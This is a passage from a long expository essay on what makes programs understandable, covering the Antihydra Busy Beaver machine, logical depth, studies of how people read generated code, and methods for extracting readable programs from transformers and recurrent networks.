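So h runs 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and c runs 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11. The machine halts if odd values ever outnumber even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even values were as random as coin tosses, c would tend to rise. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports a simulation of 2^38 rounds, about 275 billion, after which c had passed 2^37. In the coin-toss model, the chance of c ever falling from there to −1 is below 10^−28,000,000,000. But the values of h are not random, and no one has proved whether the machine halts. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem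 about a similar rule, although Brubaker stresses that solving either one would not automatically solve the other. The wiki still marks Antihydra as unsolved, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 1,303 undecided six-state machines as of 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once.

A reader can do well on several tests of understanding Antihydra and still be unable to answer the open question about it. Anyone who has read its three rules can predict the next value, make a sensible edit or spot a planted fault. But the open question is about all future rounds at once, and rewriting the rules more clearly would not answer it.

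Finding such rules is itself hard, but researchers have begun to automate it. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google DeepMind that records a machine's run, groups the tape into blocks of repeated symbols and prompts the language model Gemini to write a short program predicting how the blocks change. In the paper's worked example, a first draft of the rules for Antihydra predicts the recorded changes correctly but has no rule for halting, because the machine did not halt in the recorded run. The system therefore lets the model start the machine from tapes it chooses, including ones that might never arise in a real run. The machine halts when started from a tape with an empty first block and nine 1s in the last block, which reveals the missing rule.

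The system found compact rules for eleven six-state machines that had no documented analysis, and proved in Lean that the rules match the machines. It is still unknown whether those machines halt. Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call them "cryptids". Busy Beaver researchers use that name for machines like Antihydra, but their definition is stricter because it also requires that the underlying mathematical problem be recognised as hard.

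### Logical depth and sophistication

In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed a measure of the work that separates a short program from its output, which he called logical depth. In a simplified form, the depth of a string x is

depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : p prints x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and s is a small allowance that lets a program slightly longer than the shortest count if it is much faster. A record of coin tosses and the repeated pattern 0001 are both shallow, because a program close to the shortest prints each of them quickly. A deep string has a short program, but every program of about that length takes a long time to print it.

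The list of which five-state machines halt is probably deep. A short program can print it by running each of the 181,385,789 machines for up to 47,176,870 steps, or at most about 8.6 × 10^15 steps in total. Printing a stored copy would be much faster, but the copy takes about 181 million bits at one bit per machine. Unless someone finds a program that is both short and fast, a user has to choose one or the other.

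Depth accounts for the computation time of a long run, but this is only part of what makes Antihydra hard. Either "print yes" or "print no" immediately gives the correct answer to whether Antihydra halts, so the answer has no depth, but we have no way to tell which of the two programs is right.

Moshe Koppel's sophistication, which he introduced in 1987, measures how much of a description is structure. It splits the description into a program p, which must halt on any input, and data d. In the form commonly used for finite strings,

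soph_c(x) = min { |p| : p(d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }

where c is again a small allowance. For coin tosses, p can be "print the data", so the sophistication is tiny even though the description is as long as the record. Something similar is true of a telephone directory. It takes a great many bits, but once readers know how the entries are laid out there is little left to learn.

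Sophistication can't explain why a short program is hard to understand, because it never exceeds K(x) + c, so the output of a short program has low sophistication. It explains the opposite case, where a long description is easy because most of it is data. Sophistication and K(x) also depend only on the output, not on how a program is written. Giving every register in Massalin's converter a helpful name would change neither number. Neither measure therefore accounts for reused values, missing redundancy or unfamiliar instructions.

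### Why a search has no need for layers

According to Flint's *Search versus design*, people design things, including programs, by alternating between construction and factorization. In construction, they put parts together until something works. In factorization, they rearrange the result into pieces, each with a simple and accurate story, such as "give this function a starting point and it returns the minimum". Flint calls a piece together with its story an abstraction layer. People can build on the piece while remembering only its story, and can inspect the piece if they doubt the story.

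A search constructs and evaluates candidate programs without needing to factorize them, because trial and error works equally well whether or not anyone can understand the candidates. Flint adds that most possible programs are unwieldy, so a process that does not aim for comprehensible ones will usually miss them. Even if a neural network's training began from a well-organised state, each small adjustment would probably move the network away from that state.

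Flint's example is a network trained to sort lists of whole numbers. It may pass every test, but there will always be lists longer than any it was tested on. Before trusting it where lives depended on the answer, Flint would take the network apart and try to write down what each piece does. A sorting program that someone designed already has distinct pieces and an explanation of each. Flint also warns that an explanation people find simple may not have a short description length, since people understand new things by analogy with what they already know.

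Massalin's converter fits this account well. It has 18 instructions, too many for a full search, which could handle only about a dozen, so Massalin ran the search in three parts. The program does have layers, but a person chose their boundaries. Surprisingly, the first six instructions are the two-digit converter that the superoptimizer had found earlier, now working on four pairs of digits at once. A search can evidently produce a reusable piece without being set up to look for one, though a person had to recognise it.

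The counting argument is weaker because it is true of programs picked at random. Searches don't pick at random, and the shortest program for a task is unusual. Busy Beaver research offers some evidence that programs nobody designed, such as the five-state champion, can have simple descriptions. According to Brubaker, the most notable five- and six-state machines that researchers have studied all turned out to have fairly simple high-level descriptions, although some researchers had expected the longest-running machines to be "spaghetti code" with none. This doesn't settle the matter, because machines that people have managed to describe are more likely to become notable. Michel also worked out the champion's description after the machine had been found, which is the extra work that Flint says a search leaves to its readers.

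### Structure and names

If a search leaves out both layers and names, it matters which is harder to restore. Researchers discussed this question online while debating whether symbolic models are easier to interpret than neural networks. One participant, who works on probabilistic programming, distinguished structural interpretability from naming interpretability. A program has structural interpretability if people can make sense of its parts and how they connect. It has naming interpretability if the parts also have informative labels. Programs learned from data often have meaningless variable names, but the participant argued that their structure is usually readable because the people who set up the search choose its building blocks. For instance, a system that describes time series can combine parts that represent a linear trend, a repeating cycle or a sudden change. A reader can see at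 once whether the result includes a cycle, whatever its variables are called. Language models could relabel the code with informative names later.

Another participant accepted this for small models but doubted it would hold for much larger ones. A program that generates handwritten letters can have a clear structure, but one that models the whole world, from the usual colour of tyres to tricks for solving equations, might be a billion times more complicated. The same method might then produce a program nobody could follow. It is also hard to see what names anyone could give to the hunches of a great physicist. This participant agreed that symbolic programs would be easier to interpret than neural networks, but thought this would not matter if both were unreadable at the scale of human-level AI.

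The first participant replied that large, readable models already exist, and named the game engine Unity, the film-rendering software RenderMan and a simulator of worldwide epidemics. No single person understands the whole of any of these, but people can use and extend them. They are good examples of large programs that aren't obscure. But people designed all three, layer by layer, and the participant conceded that automatic methods are only beginning to do anything similar. The examples therefore support Flint's case for design and leave open whether a search could do as well.

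Massalin's programs suggest that structure is harder to restore than names and comments. Labels such as "hundreds" and a note that 256 − 128 − 32 + 4 = 100 would make the middle of the decimal converter readable without changing any instructions. Labels and notes would help much less in the sign program, where no single name fits the carry. It means that x is negative when one instruction reads it, and that x is not zero when another does. To make this clear, an editor would have to split the carry into two values, which would make the program longer.

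## What do people understand when they are tested on programs?

Only an experiment can show whether readers would find the longer sign program easier. Michie's three criteria for machine learning also call for such experiments. A system meets his weak criterion if it uses sample data to do better on later data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong criterion, described earlier, adds that people must learn from the result. A neural network that gets all 64 lockers right meets only the weak criterion. A system that prints "even lockers are open; reverse 10 and 37" also meets the strong one, but we have to test readers to find out whether it meets the ultra-strong one.

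### Programs with an invented concept

Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, tested 78 cognitive science students on logic programs for four family relations. All the students had taken at least one course in Prolog, a logic programming language. They saw a family tree and the definition of a relation called only "p", then answered seven questions about who stood in that relation to whom. Put into words, one version of the program for "great-grandparent" has three rules:

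1. X is a p of Y if X is a p1 of someone who is a p1 of someone who is a p1 of Y.
2. X is a p1 of Y if X is Y's father.
3. X is a p1 of Y if X is Y's mother.

The relation p1, which means "parent", is an invented predicate, a new concept that some learning systems add to a program. Without p1, the definition needs eight rules, one for each sequence of fathers and mothers. Each student saw two programs with the invented predicate and two without it. Some students saw the names "father" and "mother", and others saw "q1" and "q2".

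An invented predicate does not always make a program shorter. The table gives symbol counts, using the measure of textual complexity described earlier. The mean scores combine the published averages for students who named the relation correctly, incorrectly or not at all.

| Relation | Symbols without p1 | Symbols with p1 | Mean score out of 7 | Students who named it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
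| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 | 28 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 | 50 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 | 54 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 | 32 |

Students scored highest on great-grandparent, which has by far the longest program without p1. They scored lowest on ancestor, whose definition refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of an ancestor of Y. Every student saw the relations in the order of the table, so practice could have raised scores on great-grandparent and tiredness could have lowered them on ancestor.

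The invented predicate, p1, cuts the great-grandparent program to a quarter of its length. Even for this program, it helped only students who saw "q1" and "q2" and did not have to name the relation before answering. They got an estimated 1.6 more questions right with p1 than without it (p = 0.09, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time). This is weak evidence because it is one borderline result among many comparisons.

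Familiar names had a somewhat clearer effect. Students who saw "father" and "mother" scored higher on average on all four relations, but the gap was statistically significant only for grandfather, where it was about 1.5 questions. Students who worked out what p meant also did better. On ancestor, those who named it correctly averaged 5.8, while those who named it incorrectly averaged 3.1. But asking students to name the relation before answering did not generally raise their scores, so naming it correctly may reflect understanding more than produce it.

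The results also depend on the readers. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, who had a strong background in Prolog and logic, 13 answered everything correctly, and most could name the relations regardless of the names they were shown. Although Schmid and colleagues define comprehensibility as how accurately people answer without looking at the program again, the students saw it again alongside the first question, so some may have traced the rules one at a time without forming an idea of the relation.

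### When an explanation does harm

Muggleton and colleagues later reported the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, in which people classified new cases better after seeing a machine-learned program. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* asked whether such a program could also make people worse. Its measure of explanatory effect is a subtraction:

effect = accuracy after examples and an explanation − accuracy after examples alone

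Most people already know noughts and crosses, so the researchers disguised it as the "Island Game". Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each winning set corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone learned which move was right. One group also received text and pictures generated from the rules that MIPlain had learned.

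The researchers expected an explanation to help only if it fell within a "cognitive window" with two limits. One limit is on how many possible programs a learner has to search through. If a learner builds rules from m templates, using p predicate symbols and up to j conditions per rule, the number of possible programs with n rules is

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

With four templates, five predicates and two conditions, there are 4 × 5³ = 500 ways to write one rule and about 3 × 10¹³ ways to write five rules.

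The other limit is on the effort of applying the rules. The researchers estimate this effort by adding up the symbols in everything a person must evaluate. A board counts as ten symbols, and working out a single move counts as 34. They compared MIPlain's program with one from MIGO, an earlier system whose only concepts are making a move and recognising a win. To win in two moves, a player following MIGO's rules must find a move that stops the opponent from winning at once and leaves a winning reply to everything the opponent can do. MIPlain also has the concept of a pair, which is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rule is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, so a player can count lines instead of imagining replies. For wins in three moves, MIPlain adds five rules and MIGO only two, but MIPlain's program still takes less estimated effort,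 so it should be easier to use even though it is longer.

Participants did significantly better with an explanation than without one when it stayed within limits on both length and difficulty of execution. When it did not, they did significantly worse than people who had learned from the examples alone. According to the researchers, explanations did harm when there were too many possible programs for people to search through and the explanation offered no shortcut for applying it. They conclude that only a theory that is short and simple to execute can help.

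The limit on possible programs is hard to use in advance because it differs between groups of people, and because the hypothesis about harm treats a theory as too complex if participants can't fully recall it. The hypothesis therefore explains harmful results better than it predicts them. The trial still shows that giving people a correct program can be worse than giving them no program, which an experiment without an examples-only group would miss.

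### Do people choose the shortest program?

Researchers can also learn what people find natural by letting them write the program. In *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction*, Ho, Sanborn and colleagues (2018) analysed data from 77 people who watched a robot walk around a grid and switch on lights. The participants had to reconstruct the program behind the walk, and earned a bonus for coming close to the original. They could store sequences of instructions as subroutines and reuse them.

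Ho and colleagues compared these reconstructions with programs that a computer had sampled from those producing the same walk. People's programs were longer than the sampled ones, with shorter main programs, fewer but longer subroutines, and less nesting. In the paper's example, a human-written program has 33 instructions and a computer-generated one has 26. The human-written program has a subroutine for walking to the second staircase and climbing it. This subroutine runs only once, so it saves no instructions. In five tests, a statistical model that scored programs by length alone could never distinguish people's programs from the sampled ones, while a model with twelve features, such as nesting depth and main program length, succeeded every time.

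However, the sampled programs were already compact. Every subroutine had to contain at least two instructions and run at least twice, which rules out the staircase subroutine and many needlessly long programs. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work with the same game, in which people solving puzzles freely favoured shorter programs. So people seem to like short programs, but will accept extra length to keep the main program simple.

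People may also choose subroutines for tasks they have yet to meet, as Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, argue. Sixty participants built patterns on a 10 × 10 grid by combining, subtracting and reflecting simple shapes. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later use. The value of a set of helpers H is

Σ |h| × occ(h), summed over the helpers h in H

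where |h| is the size of a helper and occ(h) is the number of solutions that contain it, leaving out cases where it is only part of another helper. A helper of size 5 that occurs in four solutions is worth 20. Retrospective compression picks the helpers with the highest value for the patterns built so far, while prospective compression also counts patterns still to come.

In the first experiment, each pattern extended an earlier one, so both strategies worked well. In the second, the 16 patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden component, and no pattern in a group was a shortcut to another. People's helpers were more useful over the whole series than those chosen by retrospective compression or by the language model GPT-5.2, and nearly as useful as the best ones that could be chosen with hindsight. People averaged 4.5 steps per pattern, compared with 9.6 for programs written without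 helpers.

These human helpers were the ones that participants saved most often when their choices were pooled. Pooling filters out individual mistakes, so the typical participant may have done worse. Hernandez Cano and colleagues also did not build a learner that predicts future patterns, so their results are better evidence against purely retrospective compression than for any particular account of what people do instead. If people do plan ahead, the shortest program for today's task may not be the one they want to keep.

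People simplify when they make mistakes, according to *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a correct program for the puzzle. The researchers kept an edited program if it produced the same wrong answer, and deleted any lines that no longer affected the output. They found such a program for about half of the wrong answers they tried to model.

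For puzzles with human-written correct programs, the programs fitted to people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. In one puzzle from another set, the correct rule tries eight rotations and reflections of a picture and picks the one that matches the surrounding cells. A common wrong answer fits a program that always applies the same reflection and is 14 lines shorter. About a fifth of the errors the researchers could model fit rules that work on some of the examples but not all. In terms of the two-part code, these people reduced L(H) but ignored the bits needed for L(D|H).

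The method is biased towards short programs because its edits can remove lines but never add them. To allow for this, LeGris and colleagues applied the same procedure to correct answers, and those programs came out 5.2% shorter. This control may be too lenient, because the original program already gives the correct answer, while a program for a wrong answer has to be changed. Any change that replaces a calculation with a fixed value makes earlier lines redundant. The method also couldn't model half of the errors, and some of those may come from rules more complicated than the correct one.

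People in this study inferred rules from examples rather than reading programs. If readers simplify in the same way, someone who studies the locker program might remember that even-numbered lockers are open and forget the two exceptions.

### Names and control flow

Researchers can also change a program's text without changing what it computes. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the outputs of short functions. The 20 functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript, each had fewer than 15 lines in their original form. Each function had five versions, and no student saw more than one version of a function. Some versions replaced the names with uninformative or misleading ones. Others rearranged the control flow, for instance by moving a simple comparison into a separate function.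 Each student had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions, with pencil and paper but no computer tools. This table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | JavaScript | Python | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43 | 38 | 40 |
| Uninformative names | 21 | 53 | 39 |
| Misleading names | 26 | 50 | 38 |
| Rearranged control flow | 26 | 43 | 34 |
| Rearranged control flow and uninformative names | 16 | 48 | 31 |

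In Nguyen and colleagues' JavaScript results, performance does not fall steadily as the obfuscation gets stronger, although they say it does. Uninformative names alone lowered performance more than either misleading names or rearranged control flow. In Python, students did worst on the original code. The researchers suggest that meaningful names tempted students to guess, and that removing them made students trace the logic.

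That may be reading too much into so few answers. A rough test that treats every answer as independent estimates how likely gaps this large would be if the names made no difference. The probability is about 9% for the gap between original and uninformative names in Python and about 12% for the overall drop from 40% to 31%. The drop from 43% to 21% in JavaScript is better supported, with a probability of about 1.5%.

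The experiment probably also understates how much names help. Even in the original version, the researchers replaced each function's own name with a neutral one, because a name such as "bubblesort" would let students answer without reading the code. People reading real code would normally see the function's name.

In both languages, students who got the versions with misleading names right generally took longer than those who got them wrong, whereas in most other versions correct answers were faster. This fits the idea that people who answer quickly are more likely to be misled by the names, though the study didn't observe how students reasoned.

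A function's output may be hard to work out even when the function has good names and a clear structure. One function that students were tested on returns a term of a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7 and so on. Students had to find the value for an input of 14, which is 927. Of the 12 students who saw this function in its original form or with misleading names, only one got it right. Working up from the start of the sequence takes 12 additions, but following the function's instructions literally takes 3,313 calls, so a student could understand the rule perfectly and still get the answer wrong. Many of the wrong answers were numbers such as 12, 15 or 5, which suggests that those students guessed.

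*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) gave the same functions to seven language models. Four had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, and they tended to fail where the students failed. The rank correlation between their accuracy and the students' ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. For the other three models, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.10. The model that matched the students most closely answered at most 6% of questions correctly on any version of the code, while the most accurate model reached 64% on the original version. So the order of difficulty can be similar for a model and for people even when the model is rarely correct. All seven models were small and dated from 2023 to 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

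Le and colleagues also divide the students by experience. The most experienced group scored 56% on code with misleading names and 40% on the original code, which Le and colleagues take as a sign that experts rely on structure. But the 56% appears to be only 15 correct answers out of 27.

### Do code metrics predict understanding?

If a computer could predict which programs people understand, there would be less need to test readers. The simplest possible predictor is length. In the obfuscation study, accuracy generally fell as functions got longer, but it varied widely among functions of fewer than ten lines. With uninformative names, however, students did better on longer functions, perhaps because these gave more clues to what the code did. Name length was not significantly related to accuracy.

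Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, which for simple code is the number of decision points plus one. In JavaScript, accuracy fell as complexity rose, but in Python students did best on functions of medium complexity. All the functions had complexity scores between 4 and 8, and with only ten functions per language, one unusually hard function can change the pattern.

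Cyclomatic complexity can be especially misleading for programs produced by search. The C version of the sign function has two comparisons, so it scores 3. Massalin's four-instruction version has no branches and scores 1, so the metric rates it as simpler despite its convoluted use of the carry. The metric measures only the difficulty that comes from branches, and a search for the shortest program can replace branches with code that is hard to follow for other reasons.

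Readability scores combine several features of the code, usually to predict people's ratings. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2023) compared four such scores with the opinions of 390 programmers on 120 Java programs written by ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, all of which ran and had at most 50 lines. Agreement between each score and the majority opinion is measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

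| Readability score | Agreement with programmers | Programs rated readable, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalabrino | 0.325 | 73 |
| Mi | 0.033 | 82 |
| Posnett | −0.036 | 118 |
| Dorn | −0.038 | 77 |

Posnett's score is the closest to description length. It uses only the number of lines, the variety of symbols and Halstead volume, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write out the symbols. It rated 118 of the 120 programs readable, so it could hardly separate clear programs from unclear ones. Scalabrino's score, which did best, uses 104 features, including the text of names and comments as well as the structure of the code.

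The programmers didn't agree much with one another either. Their agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, and only 0.16 among those who considered themselves advanced. A score can't closely match the ratings of programmers who disagree this much. When Sergeyuk and colleagues interviewed 15 other developers about what makes code readable, code structure came up 30 times, naming 14 times and length seven times. These are all opinions, which Scalabrino's score predicts moderately well. The study did not test whether programmers could use the programs they called readable.

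### Tasks, readers and sizes still untested

These experiments mostly test prediction, one of the four tasks that define understanding here. People classified family members, chose moves or gave outputs. Nobody had to edit a generated program for a new purpose or find a fault planted in it, which are the abilities a maintainer needs most.

The programs were also small, and the ideas behind them were mostly familiar. A student who worked out that p1 meant "parent" could stop reading the rules and use what they already knew about families. Many generated programs don't express a familiar concept, and Schmid and colleagues wanted to study unfamiliar relations next. A 15-line function fits on one page, so these results are weak evidence of how well people understand a program they must explore over several days. Most test-takers were students or online participants, and the 390 programmers in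 the Java study gave only ratings.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of length. The comparison with and without "parent" comes closest, but the invented predicate organises the program as well as shortening it, so any benefit could come from either. A study could separate the two by giving one group of assembly programmers Massalin's four instructions and another group the compiler's nine, then asking both groups to change the program so that small readings count as zero.

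## How readable are programs extracted from neural networks?

The programs in those experiments only had to give the right answers. A program extracted from a neural network has to match the network, including its mistakes, or it doesn't explain that network. Since 2023 researchers have found several ways to extract such programs, and they check the match carefully, but they haven't tested whether people can use the programs.

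### From sixteen million lines to three

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers built like GPT-2. They write the programs in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. D-RASP has four main operations:

- "select" scores how relevant each position in the input is to another position.
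- "aggregate" uses those scores to average information from the current position and earlier ones.
- "element_wise_op" applies a function at each position separately.
- "project" turns the result into a score for each symbol that could come next.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so one list of numbers soon mixes information that arrived by many routes. The first step in extracting a program is a translation that gives each route its own variable. It starts with two variables, one for the symbol at each position and one for the position itself, and most later variables are also lists of symbols or positions that a person can label. The translation is exact if a fixed linear formula can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers according to their spread.

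The exact program becomes enormous as layers are added. In a network with four attention heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from two at the start to 20,000 after the fourth. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables it might compare. The program is therefore 56 lines long for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 lines long for a four-layer network.

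In the second step, pruning, the researchers remove whatever has little effect on the output, then try to replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with named operations from a library, such as "k == q", which selects matching symbols. An extraction succeeds if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training. The researchers then keep the shortest program that passes. The 56-line and 16-million-line programs both came from networks trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string, and both shrank to three lines that count the symbols and pick the one with the highest count.

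If a program needs only 90% agreement with the network to be accepted, it can leave out what a reader most needs to know. For example, "Even lockers are open" agrees with the locker network on 62 of 64 lockers (97%), so it would pass despite omitting both exceptions.

One of the recovered programs handles strings of brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one, nested at most four deep. At each position it has to say which symbols may come next:

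```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
    # share of each symbol so far
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
    # apply a learned function, f
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
    # use the results as scores
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
    # allow symbols with positive scores
```

Every string begins with a start marker. After "aab", the string is therefore 1/4 marker, 2/4 "a" and 1/4 "b". The share of "a" exceeds that of "b" by 1/4, and dividing this by the marker's share gives a nesting depth of 1. According to Huang and colleagues, f allows another "a" if the depth is below four, a "b" if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is exactly zero. After "aab", the program therefore allows "a" or "b" but not the end.

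With this explanation the program is easy to follow. But its four lines contain neither the number four nor a comparison. Both are hidden in f, which Huang and colleagues explain by showing what it does to 11 sample inputs, so the line count leaves out most of what a reader has to learn. Someone could change the written rule to allow five levels of nesting by editing one number, but the extracted program has no such number.

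Other programs are easier to understand from their text. The one for copying a string without repeated symbols uses only named operations. It records which symbol comes before each position, finds the position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current symbol, and outputs the symbol there. For example, when copying 14, 23, 6, 9, after writing 23 it finds the position preceded by 23 and writes 6.

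### Which networks gave short programs

Success depended mainly on whether a network could handle longer strings than it had seen in training. Huang and colleagues trained the networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150.

| Type of task | Tasks | Networks that worked on longer strings | Of these, yielded a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting | 11 | 8 | 8 |
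| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

In these tests, no network that failed on longer strings yielded a program. The three algorithmic tasks that yielded no program were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. In the five languages where a network generalised but yielded no program, layer normalisation mattered too much for a linear formula to replace it.

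The match between generalising and yielding a program was slightly weaker when the researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starting points. On one copying task all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs, and on another task two yielded programs although none generalised. Networks trained on the same task could also yield different programs. On the most-frequent-symbol task all ten networks gave the same program, but nine networks trained to copy a string backwards gave four different ones. An extracted program therefore describes the network it came from, and another network may do the same task differently.

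Huang and colleagues also looked at six networks that got at least 99.4% right at the training lengths but did badly on longer strings. Three of the six became extractable when the program only had to match the network at the training lengths. So a network can do a task almost perfectly at those lengths without the method finding a program in it. Huang and colleagues treat these failures as evidence that such networks contain no short algorithm, though they concede that the method could also miss one. Either way, the method is least useful for networks that fail on new inputs, which are the ones an auditor would most want to read.

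Bakalova (2026), in a blog post also titled *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, calls the programs "short and interpretable" and explains four of them. The explanations are clear, but a reader who has seen them can't judge how clear the code is on its own. To test that, researchers could give people only a program and its tables of numbers, then ask them what the program does with the input "aaaa".

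### Python for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) explain attention heads in ordinary language models one at a time. An attention head assigns weights that determine how much each word fragment in a text draws on the others. In most current language models, a fragment can draw only on itself and earlier fragments. Their procedure has four steps.

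1. Record the head's weights on a set of simple stories.
2. Summarise the strongest 2.5% of the weights in a prompt, and ask a language model for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the weights.
3. Show the language model where its function did best and worst, ask for one revision, and keep whichever version does better on new sentences.
4. Compare each head with the programs written for all the heads in its model, and keep the best match.

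This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150 in fees. To score a program, the researchers compare the head's weights A with the program's weights Â:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the first word and 0.2 on the previous word. A program that puts all its weight on the first word scores 0.8 / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.67. Because the weights for each fragment add up to 1, a score of 0.69 means the program puts about 82% of the weight in the right place.

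That was the mean score for the best programs on GPT-2. The mean was 0.74 for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and 0.79 for a Llama model with 3 billion. An appendix gives 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama without explaining why these figures differ from the others. The fit was much worse for BERT, an older model whose heads can also draw on later words. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of heads score below 0.6 and that many high-scoring programs are not very complex.

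They also put the programs' weights into the running models, starting with the heads that fitted best. They report that replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% by the time a tenth of the heads had been replaced. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, scores did not fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30–40% of the heads.

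### Whose program is it?

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best-fitting program was one that the language model had written for a different head. Using programs written for other heads raised the mean score from 0.46 to 0.61 for GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 for TinyLlama.

When a program written for one head is borrowed for another, its names and comments still record what the language model that wrote it thought the first head was doing. Suppose it wrote a function called "link_verb_to_subject" for one head, and the function also fits a second head because both put most of their weight on the first word. The function may describe the second head's weights accurately, but its name would mislead readers about what that head is for. Hayes and colleagues' chart of GPT-2's head types has this weakness because it groups the programs by their written descriptions. Borrowing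 also helps readers, because one program that fits many heads leaves them fewer programs to learn.

Replacing heads with programs gave better perplexity than deleting them at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama, but in TinyLlama there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On the benchmarks, replacement and deletion gave nearly the same results up to about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads replaced or deleted mostly attend to a fixed place in the text and contribute little. They still conclude that the programs almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of heads. The benchmarks don't support this for GPT-2, because deleting the same heads did about as little harm. A program for one of these heads may accurately describe where it attends without explaining anything the model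 does.

Even a perfect program of this kind would cover only part of what an attention head does. The program determines where the head gets information, but the model's weights still determine what the head passes on and how later layers use it.

### Networks designed for extraction

Some researchers change the network to make extraction easier. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a "Discrete Transformer" that stores each intermediate result as a separate number. Each attention head can fetch only one earlier number, and each small sub-network can usually combine only two. Early in training the network may blend several choices, but the researchers gradually restrict it to one.

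The extraction method first tests whether each attention head fetches from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. It then searches for a formula that reproduces each sub-network, and joins the pieces by working backwards from the output. The extracted programs scored 100% on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they scored 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced brackets, 67% on division by three and 2% on motion in a magnetic field. They also closely reproduced five tasks with continuous values.

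One task is to output 1 if the current bit x differs from the previous bit y, and 0 otherwise. With coefficients rounded, the extracted program amounts to

v = (y − 0.41) × (x − 0.41) × 3.57 − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.10y + 0.07y

The two y terms are there because two heads fetch the same bit. If x and y are both 1, v is 0.63 and the output is −0.01, which rounds to 0. Few people could see from these lines what the program is for. Zhang and colleagues then use an algebra tool, SymPy, to simplify the program to

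output = x + y − 2xy

This is much better, although a programmer would probably have written "x != y". Most of the readability comes from the simplification, which works because the task has a short formula.

A network's design also affects which program it learns. For a task that simulates a spring, the network usually learned to compute each output from the previous two. When the researchers blocked access to those, it learned a different rule that uses the output from three steps back. The two rules are mathematically equivalent, so comparing outputs would not reveal which one a network used.

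In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues had earlier extracted Python programs from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. Their system, MIPS, looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It converts the network's states to bits or whole numbers, then searches for a formula to describe each update. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. One of its programs adds binary numbers with a carry, as people do by hand, and the researchers proved with a verification tool that it works for all binary numbers.

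MIPS also produced two programs that output the sum of the last five inputs. The researchers simplified the network's weights, without changing its behaviour, before MIPS produced the second.

| | Without simplification | With simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of a, b, c, d, e | 198, −11, −3, 483, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| New value of b for input x | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| Output after the update | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

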